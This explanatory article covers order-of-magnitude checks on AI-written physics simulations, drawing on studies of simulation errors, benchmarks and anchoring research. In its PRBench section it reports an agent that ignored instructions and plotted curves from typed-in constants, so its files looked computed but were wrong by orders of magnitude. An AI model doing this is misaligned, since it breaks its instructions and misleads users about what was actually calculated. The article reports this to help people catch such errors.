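# Order-of-magnitude checks on AI-generated predictions for physics experiments

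## What an order-of-magnitude check is and what it needs

An order-of-magnitude check is a quick test of whether a calculated number could be roughly right. *Anubuddhi* (Rithvik, 2025) reports an AI-written simulation of an optics experiment that predicted 2.7 billion counts in one second from each light detector. Real detectors of that type can register at most tens of millions in that time.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two values three orders apart differ by a factor of about a thousand. The detector prediction was about two orders of magnitude too high. A gross error is a numerical error of a factor of ten or more. A structural error is a mistake in the physical model or the experimental layout, such as a missing mirror or the wrong equation, and it may not make any number look odd. A plausibility check compares a predicted value with what physics and past measurements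 allow. An order-of-magnitude check is a plausibility check that looks for gross errors. Both need a reference value, which is the limit, range or measured number that the prediction is compared with.

### The habit of estimating first

Physicists made such estimates long before AI. The best-known example is Fermi's estimate of the strength of the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, Fermi describes standing about ten miles away and dropping small pieces of paper from about six feet as the blast wave passed. The paper shifted by about 2½ metres, from which he estimated that the blast was equivalent to that of ten thousand tons of TNT. This was the right order of magnitude, since radiochemical analysis gave a total of about 21 thousand tons, which includes heat and radiation that did not move the paper.

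Physicists now call this kind of rough calculation a Fermi estimate. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) lists its ingredients as personal knowledge, memorised numbers and rules for approximating. In *Spacetime Physics, Second Edition*, Taylor and Wheeler (1992) tell students to "Make an estimate before every calculation." Many students never learn this habit. In *Using math in physics* (2020), a University of Maryland physics teacher recalls taking 12 physics courses without being given an estimation problem, and adds that many students arrive believing that physics is numerical and exact.

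AI-written calculations reverse Wheeler's order of estimating first and calculating second. The person reading the output gets a number, often to four significant figures and with a plot, before anyone has made an estimate to compare it with, and has to make one afterwards.

### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text, including program code, in reply to a written request. In Rithvik's system the request can be as short as "Design a Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer", which is an apparatus for testing whether two photons are identical. The model replies with a design, which in this case listed 21 components and their settings, including a 100-milliwatt laser, a crystal 2 mm long and two detectors that each detect 65% of the photons reaching them. A model then writes a program to simulate the design, and an ordinary computer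 runs the program and prints the numerical results. In this simulation, the count fell from 20,761 to 2,983 as the two photons' arrival times converged.

Some of the numbers in such a program come from the design, but the model supplies the physical constants, formulas, unit conversions and crystal efficiency as it writes the program. A mistake in any of these carries through to the output.

Python, the language these programs use, does not detect order-of-magnitude errors. It stops if a bracket is missing or a line divides by zero, but it keeps running if a line has an efficiency of 10⁻⁵ that should be 10⁻⁸, because both are valid numbers. Its usual format for decimals holds values up to about 10³⁰⁸, so it can store almost any physically absurd value.

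*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. A loud error crashes the simulation or gives an obviously unphysical result; the paper's example is a temperature of 3000 K where the user asked for 300 K. With a silent error, the simulation finishes and the data look plausible, but the underlying physics is wrong. Whether an error is noticed depends partly on what the operator knows. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses "false summit" for a simulation that looks correct to an operator who does not know enough to see what is wrong with it. Someone who has never used a photon detector, for example, might take 2.7 billion counts for a strong signal.

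In practice, too, a run without error messages is weak evidence that a simulation is correct. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 tasks in MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating processes such as heat flow and mechanical stress. They let three models repair their code using only the error messages from failed runs. For each of these models, 39 to 40% of the 220 cases ended with code that passed a fairly lenient test of whether it ran but encoded different physics from what the prompt had asked for. Their score mostly measures structural features and misses the size of some material coefficients, so the result is not a rate of gross numerical errors.

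The models also don't reliably detect wrong results themselves. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published physics papers, found that agents faced with wrong output almost never trace the anomaly to its cause and typically accept the output as valid.

### The physics behind the examples

Light comes in photons, each with energy hc/λ, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), c is the speed of light (3.0 × 10⁸ metres per second) and λ is the wavelength. A photon of the 405-nanometre violet light that drives many of these experiments has an energy of 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Dividing a laser's power by the photon energy gives the number of photons it emits per second, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a one-milliwatt violet laser. AI-written code often gets this step right. For example, one of Rithvik's simulations correctly gave 1.59 × 10¹⁶ photons per second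 for a 5-milliwatt red laser at 632.8 nanometres.

Many quantum optics experiments use pairs of photons produced by spontaneous parametric down-conversion (SPDC), in which a crystal turns a few of the photons from a "pump" laser into pairs of lower-energy photons. The energies of each pair add up to that of the pump photon, so one photon at 405 nanometres can become two at 810. *Absolute emission rates of Spontaneous Parametric Down Conversion* (Ling, Lamas-Linares and Kurtsiefer, 2008) cites earlier work for a figure of about one pump photon converted in 10⁸ per millimetre of typical crystal, counting pairs that leave in every direction. A pair rate, the number of pairs per second, should specify whether it counts pairs generated in the crystal, collected by the lenses or registered by the detectors, because each of these numbers is smaller than the one before.

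The detectors in the opening case are single-photon avalanche diodes, or SPADs, which turn the arrival of one photon into an electrical pulse. After each pulse, the detector cannot register another photon until its dead time has passed, which Rithvik puts at about 50 nanoseconds for a SPAD. One second holds 20 million intervals of that length, so a SPAD can count at most about 20 million photons per second. A coincidence is a detection at two or more detectors within a set time window, often a nanosecond or so. Experimenters use coincidences to pick out photons that belong to the same pair. If two detectors each detect 65% of the photons that reach them, they detect both photons in a pair about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

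Other experiments send light through a glass cell of warm gas, often rubidium. The vapour density rises steeply with temperature, and for rubidium at 50 °C it is around 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre. The fraction of the light that gets through the gas is T = exp(−OD), where OD is the optical depth. At an optical depth of 0.01 the gas transmits 99% of the light, at 1 it transmits 37%, and at 10 it transmits about one part in 20,000. Optical depth is proportional to density, so a millionfold error in the density causes a millionfold error in the optical depth.

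In electromagnetically induced transparency (EIT), two lasers shine on such a gas. The atoms absorb the weaker beam, the probe, until the second laser puts them into a quantum state that cannot absorb it, which makes the gas transparent to the probe. This change would not be visible in a gas that was already transparent, so the experiment needs a high initial optical depth.

### Three kinds of comparison

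A *hard limit* is a value that a particular device cannot exceed, or that a physical law prevents anything from exceeding. A 50-litre fuel tank cannot hold 400 litres, even if the pump's display shows that amount. A detector with a dead time of 50 nanoseconds cannot register more than 20 million counts per second.

To use a hard limit, the user needs the device's specification or the relevant law, and must be sure that the limit applies to the quantity in question. It is easy to apply a limit to the wrong quantity. For example, the detector cannot count 2.7 billion photons per second, but that many photons can reach it. At 810 nanometres, such a stream carries less than a nanowatt, which is far less than a laser pointer emits.

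A *typical range* is the span of values that people have measured in comparable cases. A month's electricity for a small flat costs tens or perhaps hundreds of euros, so a bill for 90,000 euros probably has a misplaced decimal point. A figure cited by Ling and colleagues implies that a 2 mm crystal should turn about two pump photons in 10⁸ into pairs. A program that assumes one in a thousand overestimates the rate by a factor of 50,000. Ordinary crystals do not convert that many photons, although no law of nature rules it out in general.

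Here the user needs measured values and enough judgement to say which experiments are comparable. It also helps to know how far to trust the reference value. For SPDC, *Introduction to the Absolute Brightness and Number Statistics in Spontaneous Parametric Down-Conversion* (Schneeloch, Knarr and colleagues, 2018) derived pair rates from first principles and tested them on several real sources. A later correction to its formulas, *Comments on* (2025), changed the results only by a factor of order one and brought them closer to the measurements. Uncertainty of that size cannot explain a discrepancy of a factor of 50,000.

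An *internal relation* is a rule that two or more numbers in the same calculation must satisfy together. If a timetable has a train covering 300 km in three hours at an average of 250 km/h, at least one of those numbers is wrong, and a reader can tell without knowing anything about trains.

Rithvik's simulation of a Michelson interferometer provides a laboratory example. The interferometer splits a beam of light, sends the halves to two mirrors and recombines them. As one mirror moves, the recombined light brightens and dims, and each full cycle is one fringe. The simulation correctly found that the mirror moves 316 nanometres per fringe. Rithvik's key results also include ten complete fringes from moving the mirror 100 micrometres, but 100 micrometres divided by 316 nanometres is about 316 fringes. The program may have moved the mirror only 3 micrometres, or it may have miscounted. The division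 shows that the three numbers cannot all be right, but not which one is wrong.

Checking an internal relation requires no outside reference value, but the user needs all the related numbers, which may mean getting the program to print quantities it would not otherwise print. The user also has to know the rule that relates them, which is sometimes specialist knowledge. For example, another of the simulations produced three entangled photons with a fidelity of 0.87, meaning a close match to the ideal state, and a Mermin value of 0.855. The Mermin value measures how strongly the results of measurements on the three photons are correlated, and Rithvik estimates that a fidelity of 0.87 should give about 3.4. The discrepancy is only fourfold, too small to be a gross error, but the relation is tight enough to expose it.

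### What the result of a check establishes

A value above a hard limit is wrong, provided the user has the right limit and units. If a prediction's numbers don't satisfy a relation that should hold between them, at least one of them is wrong. A value outside the typical range is weaker evidence of an error, since the range only records what people have measured so far.

Expectations can also mislead. In *Learning too well from Wheeler*, Goldman (2010) describes absorbing another of Wheeler's maxims, never to calculate without first knowing the answer. A quantity called the beta function was positive in every field theory then known. Goldman's thesis adviser suggested calculating it for a further class of theories, but Goldman passed up the chance. It turned out to be negative for those theories, and the physicists who did the calculation later won a Nobel Prize for it. If an AI-written simulation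 gives an odd count rate, an error is much more likely than a discovery, but a typical range alone cannot show which it is.

Rejecting a number also does not show whether the experiment would work. One of Rithvik's simulations put the density of a rubidium vapour millions of times too low and so predicted no visible EIT. The apparatus might still work, but the simulation is no evidence either way.

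Passing an order-of-magnitude check establishes much less than failing one. Fringe visibility, which measures the contrast between bright and dark, has to lie between 0 and 1. In a simulated "quantum eraser" experiment, two visibilities came out at 0.33 and 0.26, which are within those limits, but theory requires a value close to zero. Many harmful errors are also smaller than a factor of ten. In the molecular simulations that Park and colleagues study, the program advances in time steps, and a user might ask for steps of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond). A step of 10 femtoseconds crashes the run, but a step of 3 lets it finish with silently corrupted thermodynamics, and an order-of-magnitude check would not catch the change from 2 to 3.

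## What numerical errors to expect from AI-written calculations

The prediction of 2.7 billion detector counts came from Anubuddhi, a system that designs and simulates quantum optics experiments. Rithvik, of the Physical Research Laboratory in Ahmedabad, India, published a paper on it in December 2025 with the results of 13 test experiments. The paper lists what is right and wrong with each simulation, so it shows the kinds of errors a language model can make in a laboratory calculation.

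### How the study worked

Each test began with a one-line request, such as "Design a BB84 QKD system". BB84 is a way to share a secret key by sending single photons. The language model could use a library of more than 50 standard parts, and its designs ranged from 6 components for a Michelson interferometer to 29 for boson sampling, in which several photons interfere in a network of beam splitters. Five of the 13 experiments were textbook demonstrations, and five were quantum information protocols such as teleportation. The other three were boson sampling, electromagnetically induced transparency in rubidium vapour, and a device that converts infrared photons from telecom fibre into visible ones.

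The model then wrote two simulations of the design, one in each of two modes. The first mode restricted it to QuTiP, a Python library for quantum calculations, and mostly to states with a fixed number of photons. These states have no arrival time, so they cannot describe an experiment in which timing matters. The second mode, FreeSim, allowed any Python code. Rithvik reported whichever simulation matched the design better.

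After a free-form run, a language model compared the code and its output with the design and scored their alignment from 0 to 10. The four criteria were that the code models the intended physics, includes the main components, uses the design's parameters and calculates the quantities that the experiment is for. Of the 13 reported simulations, nine are free-form, and seven of these scored 9 and two scored 8. The other four come from the QuTiP mode, for which the paper gives a "quality rating" instead. A source of entangled photon pairs got 7, the EIT experiment and the frequency converter got 4 each, and boson sampling has no rating.

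### The numbers that came out wrong

The table lists the main numerical errors, from the largest factor to the smallest. The expected values are Rithvik's, except for the fringe count, which follows from the simulation's own fringe spacing.

| Experiment | Score | Quantity | Simulated | Expected | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHZ source (three entangled photons) | 8 | Triple coincidences per second | 1.37 × 10¹¹ | 1 to 1,000 | At least 10⁸ times too high |
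| EIT in rubidium vapour | 4 | Atoms per cubic centimetre | 16,030 | About 10¹¹ | 6 million times too low |
| Hyperentangled source (pairs entangled in two properties) | 9 | Photon pairs per second | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ per crystal | At least 10⁴ times too high |
| Hyperentangled source | 9 | Counts per detector in one second | 2.7 × 10⁹ | At most 2 × 10⁷ | At least 135 times too high |
| Michelson interferometer | 8 | Fringe visibility | 0.0192 | About 0.99 | 50 times too low |
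| Michelson interferometer | 8 | Fringes over 100 micrometres | 10 | 316 | 30 times too low |
| Frequency converter | 4 | Conversion efficiency | 5.9% | 30 to 60% | 5 to 10 times too low |
| GHZ source | 8 | Mermin value | 0.855 | About 3.4 | 4 times too low |
| Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer | 9 | Visibility | 0.75 | 0.93 | 20% too low |
| Franson interferometer (pairs entangled in time) | 9 | CHSH value | 2.12 | At most 2.0 | 6% too high |
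| Quantum eraser | 9 | Visibility with the path known | 0.33 and 0.26 | About 0 | No meaningful ratio |

Four of the 13 simulations contain at least one gross error: the GHZ source, the EIT experiment, the hyperentangled source and the Michelson interferometer. Some errors make the predictions too optimistic and others make them too pessimistic, so a user cannot correct for them by always adjusting in the same direction.

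Some small errors matter as much as large ones. The CHSH value combines four measured correlations between two photons, and a value above 2 rules out any explanation in which each photon carries its results from the start. The Franson simulation gave 2.12, but its visibility of 0.706 allows at most about 2.0. The 6% error turned a borderline result into an apparent proof of entanglement.

### The Mermin value

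The GHZ simulation has the most instructive of the smaller errors. Its target state is a superposition of VVH and HHV, where V is a vertically polarised photon and H is a horizontally polarised one. The simulated state has a fidelity of 0.873 to this target.

The Mermin value, used to test such a state, is calculated by adding or subtracting four correlations, each between −1 and 1. It can reach 4 for a perfect GHZ state but could not exceed 2 if the photons carried predetermined results. The simulation's value of 0.855 would mean that the experiment could not demonstrate the entanglement it is meant to produce, whereas Rithvik's estimate from the fidelity is about 3.4.

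The other printed results suggest that the shortfall came from three correlations that were exactly zero. With all three photons measured along the diagonal directions, the simulation gave a visibility of 0.855, the same as the Mermin value. If the other three correlations had also had a size of 0.855, the total would have been 3.42, very close to Rithvik's estimate.

Zero is the right answer for the measurements that the program simulated, although Rithvik treats the zeros as miscalculated and expects values of about ±0.707. For each of the three correlations, the program measured one photon as horizontal or vertical and the other two diagonally. The first result shows whether the photons are in the VVH or the HHV arrangement, which destroys the superposition and makes the two diagonal results random. Mermin's test instead measures one photon diagonally and the other two in circular polarisation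 for these correlations. The program therefore seems to have made a structural error, choosing the wrong measurements and then calculating their results correctly. The final result still lies between 0 and 4, so only its conflict with the fidelity reveals the error.

### Why a correct method can give wrong numbers

Rithvik's central finding is that a simulation can have "correct physics, wrong numbers", as the EIT simulation did. It used the standard equation for atoms that absorb and emit light, and its atoms settled almost perfectly into the non-absorbing state that EIT requires. But it had only a millionth of the proper number of atoms, so there was almost nothing for the light to pass through.

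The alignment score cannot separate good numbers from bad ones, because none of its criteria compares an output with a measured value or a physical limit. The BB84 simulation and the hyperentangled source both scored 9, although the simulation's results were close to the expected values and the hyperentangled source had the impossible detector counts. In the BB84 simulation, 21.97% of the photons contributed to the key (22.08% expected), and an eavesdropper caused errors in 24.5% of the bits (25% expected).

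Those two simulations took their inputs from different sources. The BB84 design specifies 10 km of fibre with a loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre, which transmits 63.1% of the photons. The detectors register 70% of these, and half of the detected events are kept after a random choice of measurement. Multiplying the three fractions gives 22.08%. Calculating a pair rate also requires the crystal's conversion efficiency, which the designs do not give, so the model had to supply a value.

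The AI supplied very different pair-production efficiencies for two photon-pair sources. In the Franson simulation, a 50-milliwatt laser produced 1.02 million pairs per second, or one pair for every 10¹¹ pump photons. The hyperentangled source used a laser of the same colour with six times the power and produced 60,000 times as many pairs, or one for every 10⁷ pump photons. The crystals were different types, but the Franson crystal was five times as long, and a longer crystal would normally produce more pairs.

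The model's instructions gave realistic ranges for inputs such as wavelengths (200 to 2,000 nanometres) and detector efficiencies (0.1 to 0.95), and the designs stayed within them. The instructions did not cover calculated values such as vapour density. As Rithvik points out, checking whether a formula gives a sensible vapour density requires someone or something to run it and compare the result with a known value.

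Some errors have causes other than missing inputs. The Michelson simulation had all the inputs it needed but still reported a visibility of 0.0192 and a fringe contrast of 0.839 for the same light, which Rithvik attributes to a bug. The frequency converter program ignored the crystal's structure and temperature, which the design specifies and which largely determine how many photons the crystal converts. It instead set the conversion strength to an arbitrary 0.3, so the resulting efficiency of 5.9% gives no information about that crystal.

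A high score does not guarantee a correct method either. The quantum eraser scored 9 despite what Rithvik calls a critical physics error, and the GHZ simulation scored 8 even though its main test used the wrong measurements.

### How far to trust the study

The study's only author chose its 13 cases. Language models gave the alignment scores. Nobody built the experiments, so there are no laboratory measurements to compare with the predictions.

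The paper also doesn't name the model that ran the tests. It lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and locally run models as options. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 from 2024, so the errors may come from a model that was already old when the tests took place in late 2025.

Some details are inconsistent. Rithvik writes that QuTiP gave the better simulation in only two experiments, but four of the reported results come from it. The EIT simulation is also described as having high alignment in the discussion but rated 4 out of 10 in the results section.

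The list of faults contains other mistakes besides the one about the Mermin correlations. Rithvik calls a conversion efficiency of 10⁻⁷ about a thousand times too high for the GHZ source's crystals, but elsewhere gives roughly 10⁻⁷ as the normal figure for the same material. Rithvik also blames the low visibility in the Hong-Ou-Mandel simulation mainly on random noise in the counts. The lowest count was 2,983, which would have noise of about 55, its square root. A visibility of 0.93 would need a lowest count of about 1,450 or less, so noise cannot be the main reason.

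The largest errors do not depend on such judgements. A detector with a dead time of 50 nanoseconds cannot take part in 137 billion coincidences per second, whatever the crystal's efficiency. The study is good evidence that some high-scoring AI-written simulations contain gross errors, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often this happens, especially with newer models.

### Physics problems with a single right answer

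Newer models are far better at physics problems that have one definite answer, but such problems were still hard for them in 2025. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 520 calculation problems in condensed matter physics, the physics of solids and liquids. The best model, Grok 4, got about 29% right.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type, leaving out Grok 4's because it did not show its working. For most models, the most common mistake was misusing a physical concept. Mathematical or logical errors typically made up 20 to 30% of mistakes. Errors in units or dimensions made up less than 2%.

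That figure describes the causes of mistakes, not their size, so it doesn't show that gross errors are rare. A wrong formula can make an answer wrong by a factor of a million without any error in the units. The error in Rithvik's rubidium density would probably count as a faulty formula. The sorting also depended on a single language model's classification of each answer.

By September 2026 the low scores were in doubt. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists at Yale and elsewhere to re-examine answers marked wrong on six sets of test problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had attempted 502 questions from four of the sets, and the original graders had rejected 250 of its answers. The reviewers found physics errors in only 12 of them. In 143 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a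 correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same value.

The 12 errors are 4.8% of the rejected answers, which is not the model's error rate. After the physicists removed or repaired the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol got between 79% and 95% right on an average attempt, depending on the question set. When two reviewers judged the same answer, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review resolved the disagreement.

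Some of the remaining mistakes would be gross errors in a laboratory calculation. One problem required the sum of three numbers. The model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192, which is too small by a factor of about 2,000. Elsewhere the model used a wavelength it had been told to exclude, or took a minus sign from a published calculation of a slightly different quantity.

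Test problems can also leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, avoided this by asking colleagues for unpublished results. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the problems take leading physicists about a day each, and Raju reported in September 2026 that the best models solved about 60% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90%, with one prompt per problem and an average cost of under three dollars per correct answer. When Raju's team asked it to find its mistakes in the rest, it identified subtle errors in the human solutions, and its score rose to 49 out of 50.

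Raju told Kagan-Kans, "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." Language models are therefore no longer simply bad at physics calculations.

### Reproducing a whole calculation

*PRBench*, which physicists at Peking University published in March 2026, tests whether an AI agent given a published physics paper can write and run code that reproduces the paper's numerical results. It has 30 tasks, four of them in quantum optics. An expert first reproduced the results for each task to provide a reference.

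The team tested GPT-5.3-Codex in two agent programs, along with Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5. Each agent attempted every task three times. A run counted as a success if it scored above 90% on understanding the method, on the code, on the accuracy of the data and on completeness. No agent succeeded on any task.

The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex program, averaged 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. All five models showed this gap. Rithvik describes the same gap, but here it was measured with named models on 30 tasks, using expert reference values.

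Small coding mistakes often caused large errors in the output. In a task on shaping ultrashort laser pulses, an agent left out a routine step that puts data in the right order. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the range of the results, which then showed almost no light. In the same task, two parameters that describe how the pulse's frequency changes were too high by factors of 20 and 62. In a nuclear physics task, the agent replaced the required equations with a simpler model. The overall binding energies were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the test allowed half a million.

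Some numbers did not come from a simulation. In a task on a chain of quantum particles, the agent wrote much of the required program but then plotted decay curves using constants it had typed in, which the instructions had forbidden. The files looked normal, but several graphs were wrong by orders of magnitude. An implausible number in an AI-written calculation may therefore be one that the program never calculated.

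A success rate of zero overstates the problem in some respects. A run could reproduce most of a paper's results and still fail. Some programs were correct in principle but too slow or too demanding for the computer. A language model graded the runs, although it had the experts' data and detailed instructions. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and *AI Is Bad at Physics*, a commentary on the benchmark, notes that GPT-5.3 was not the best available even at the time.

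Expert guidance can change the outcome. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics. The work went through more than 110 drafts and took two weeks instead of the usual year. Schwartz found the model impressively capable, but so sloppy that only an expert in the field could judge its accuracy.

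### Why these results are compatible

A test problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. For example, it might give a laser's power, its wavelength and the fraction of photons that a crystal converts, and require the number of photon pairs produced per second. GPT-5.6-Sol, which scores 92% on the corrected undergraduate problems, should be able to do the few multiplications and divisions this takes. Anubuddhi's model, however, received only the name of an experiment. It had to introduce a conversion efficiency itself, choose a value, pick the units and carry the result through several more steps.

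Undergraduate problems also come with many modelling choices already made. *AI Is Bad at Physics* gives the examples of treating a string as massless and neglecting self-inductance. Research papers leave more of these choices open, and *PRBench* found that agents tended to make the most common choice, whether or not it suited the paper. One agent misread the letter k in an older paper as a quantity that modern software writes with a similar symbol, and so mixed two incompatible sets of parameters.

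One problem in the study by Ansari and colleagues involved calculating the energy of a magnetic system, but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use for the particles' spin. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewers counted this as a fault in the question and added the missing convention, which is fair when the aim is to measure a model's ability. In a laboratory, nobody corrects the request before the model picks a convention, so the user may get a number that is four times too large.

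A model that does very well on single problems can often fail on a long program, because each value or step is another chance for error. If a program depends on 20 values and steps, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. This is only a rough illustration, since real errors are not independent and some have little effect on the result.

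Part of the contrast may reflect progress between March and November 2026, because the tests used different models. Two comparisons, each within a single study, suggest that progress doesn't explain all of it. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78% for method and 21% for data on the same PRBench tasks. The Yale group, which measured GPT-5.6-Sol's high scores on closed problems, also gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them.

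### The missing error rate

None of these studies measures how often current models make gross errors when people use them to plan real experiments. Rithvik's count of four in 13 comes closest, but the cases were not a random sample, and even in a random sample, four in 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 61%. The count may also be too low, since it includes only the errors that someone noticed.

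PRBench has better reference values, but its summary scores do not show how many of the wrong outputs were off by 20% and how many by a factor of a thousand. Raju's problems are theoretical, and the Yale group left out any question that came with a diagram. Neither tested whether a model can give the correct efficiency of a particular crystal or the correct dead time of a particular detector.

It is also unclear which quantities are most prone to error. Anubuddhi's worst errors were in absolute rates and densities, which depend on properties of materials and devices, while its probabilities and wavelengths were mostly right. That pattern makes sense, but it comes from a handful of simulations by an unidentified model. These studies don't show how much it helps to give the model the missing constants or have it look them up in a data sheet.

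To measure the error rate, researchers would need to collect ordinary requests from working laboratories, record the model's version and every value it predicted, and then wait for someone to build the apparatus and measure the same quantities. They would also have to include correct predictions, which people seldom write up.

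## How to set up and run a check

Even without a known error rate, a user can test the numbers in a particular calculation. The check has five steps:

1. List the numbers on which the experiment depends, including the intermediate ones.
2. Write down an expected range for each number before reading the model's value.
3. Put the range and the model's value in the same units.
4. Compare them on a logarithmic scale.
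5. If a value fails, work back to the first intermediate value that is wrong.

### Listing the numbers

A check should cover the intermediate numbers as well as the final result, because two errors can cancel and because a wrong result does not show where the mistake is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) lays out a calculation as a tree, with the result at the top and the numbers that produce it on the branches. Its tree for US oil imports has 3 × 10⁸ cars, 10⁴ miles per car per year, 1/25 of a gallon per mile and 1/40 of a barrel per gallon, with a factor of 2 for other uses of oil and a factor of 0.5 for the share that is imported. The product is 3 billion barrels a year, within about 10% of the true figure, and anyone who doubts it can check each branch separately.

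In an AI-written simulation, many of the branches are hidden in the code. The user can ask for a program that saves every intermediate value to a file, with its unit, and wait to open the file until the ranges are ready. The user can also test whether the program really calculates these values, since one of the agents tested in PRBench plotted curves from constants it had typed in. For example, doubling the laser power should double the number of photons per second. If that number doesn't change, the program isn't using the power to calculate it.

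A number is worth checking only if a tenfold change in it would alter what the laboratory buys or builds, or whether the signal is visible. Rithvik's Michelson simulation, for example, gave the laser a coherence length of 300 km, which is the path difference over which its light can still interfere. The moving mirror changes the path by at most 0.2 mm, so the experiment would still work even if the true coherence length were 30 cm, a million times shorter.

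### Why the range comes before the answer

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman had people quickly guess the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, the median guess was 2,250 when the numbers ran from high to low and 512 when they ran from low to high. The right answer is 40,320. People apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

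*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on people's estimates, one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) showed people an anchor either before or after the background information for a question. The average gap between estimate and anchor was 51% of the gap between the true value and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68% when the background came first. Seeing the background first therefore weakened the anchor's pull, so a user is better off looking up the physics before reading the model's answer.

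The closest evidence on AI output comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but the expert's own estimate still had slightly more. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an estimate that the expert had got right alone.

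The same experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it, so following its advice was often sensible. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions whether this behaviour should be called a bias. Rosbach and colleagues also note that giving independent advice half the weight would generally be rational. But a plausibility check, unlike a joint estimate, uses the user's expectation to test the model's number, and an expectation that has already moved towards that number is a poor test of it.

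Committing to an answer first makes people more independent of the AI, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Lungren (2022) reports that participants reading medical images agreed with the AI less often if they had recorded a provisional answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises similar studies, in which people rely less on wrong recommendations but experts also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the model's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick to a wrong first guess.

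These studies did not involve physicists, or numbers that might be wrong by a factor of a million. Still, writing down a range before seeing the answer takes little time and stops the user from stretching the range afterwards to fit. If the user has already seen the answer, a colleague who hasn't can set the range. If the answer falls outside the range, both are worth rechecking, because the range may be wrong.

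### Where the range comes from

The reference values used to set a range have to come from outside the calculation. The table lists the main sources and the details to record with each value.

| Source | Useful for | Conditions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements on the same or similar apparatus | Count rates, losses, signal sizes | Laser power, filters, and the point in the apparatus where the measurement took place |
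| Manufacturer's data sheet | Detector efficiency and dead time, mirror travel, laser linewidth | Exact model, wavelength, temperature, and whether the value is typical, guaranteed or an absolute maximum |
| Standards tables, such as the atomic data from the US standards institute NIST | Physical constants, wavelengths and lifetimes of atomic transitions | Isotope, transition, unit, stated uncertainty and edition |
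| Review papers and original research papers | Material efficiencies, typical results of whole experiments | Material, dimensions, bandwidth, and how the paper defines the quantity |

A value recorded without its conditions can make a correct prediction fail the check or a wrong one pass. For example, a silicon detector that registers 65% of photons at 810 nanometres registers almost none at 1,550. It also helps to record the source so that someone else can look it up. Rithvik suggests that a future version of Anubuddhi should compare its results with databases, and gives a sample warning for a case where the program calculates a rubidium density of 3.2 × 10⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre at 70 °C but the literature value is about 5 × 10¹¹. The warning is nearly a model record because it includes both values, the temperature and a suggestion to check the vapour pressure formula, and lacks only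 the name of the literature source.

Ranges estimated from memory tend to be too narrow. *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa, in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value half the time but did so only a third of the time. Alpert and Raiffa added that telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the error varied a lot between people and between questions. Looking up one measured value is usually a better use of the time.

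### Comparing on a logarithmic scale

Before comparing two numbers, the user converts them to the same units. ComPADRE's *The estimation tool*, a page for physics students, advises keeping units in every line of a calculation and using them to catch slips such as mixing metres with centimetres. In a density, that slip causes an error of a factor of a million, because a cubic metre contains a million cubic centimetres. Losses in decibels are also easy to misread, since 30 decibels is a factor of 1,000. The two numbers must also describe the same thing, so a rate per laser pulse is not comparable with a rate per second.

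Suppose the expected range runs from L to U. Its centre is the geometric mean of the two ends, and its half-width w is in orders of magnitude:

centre = √(LU)

w = ½ log₁₀(U/L)

A value x fails if |log₁₀(x/√(LU))| is greater than w.

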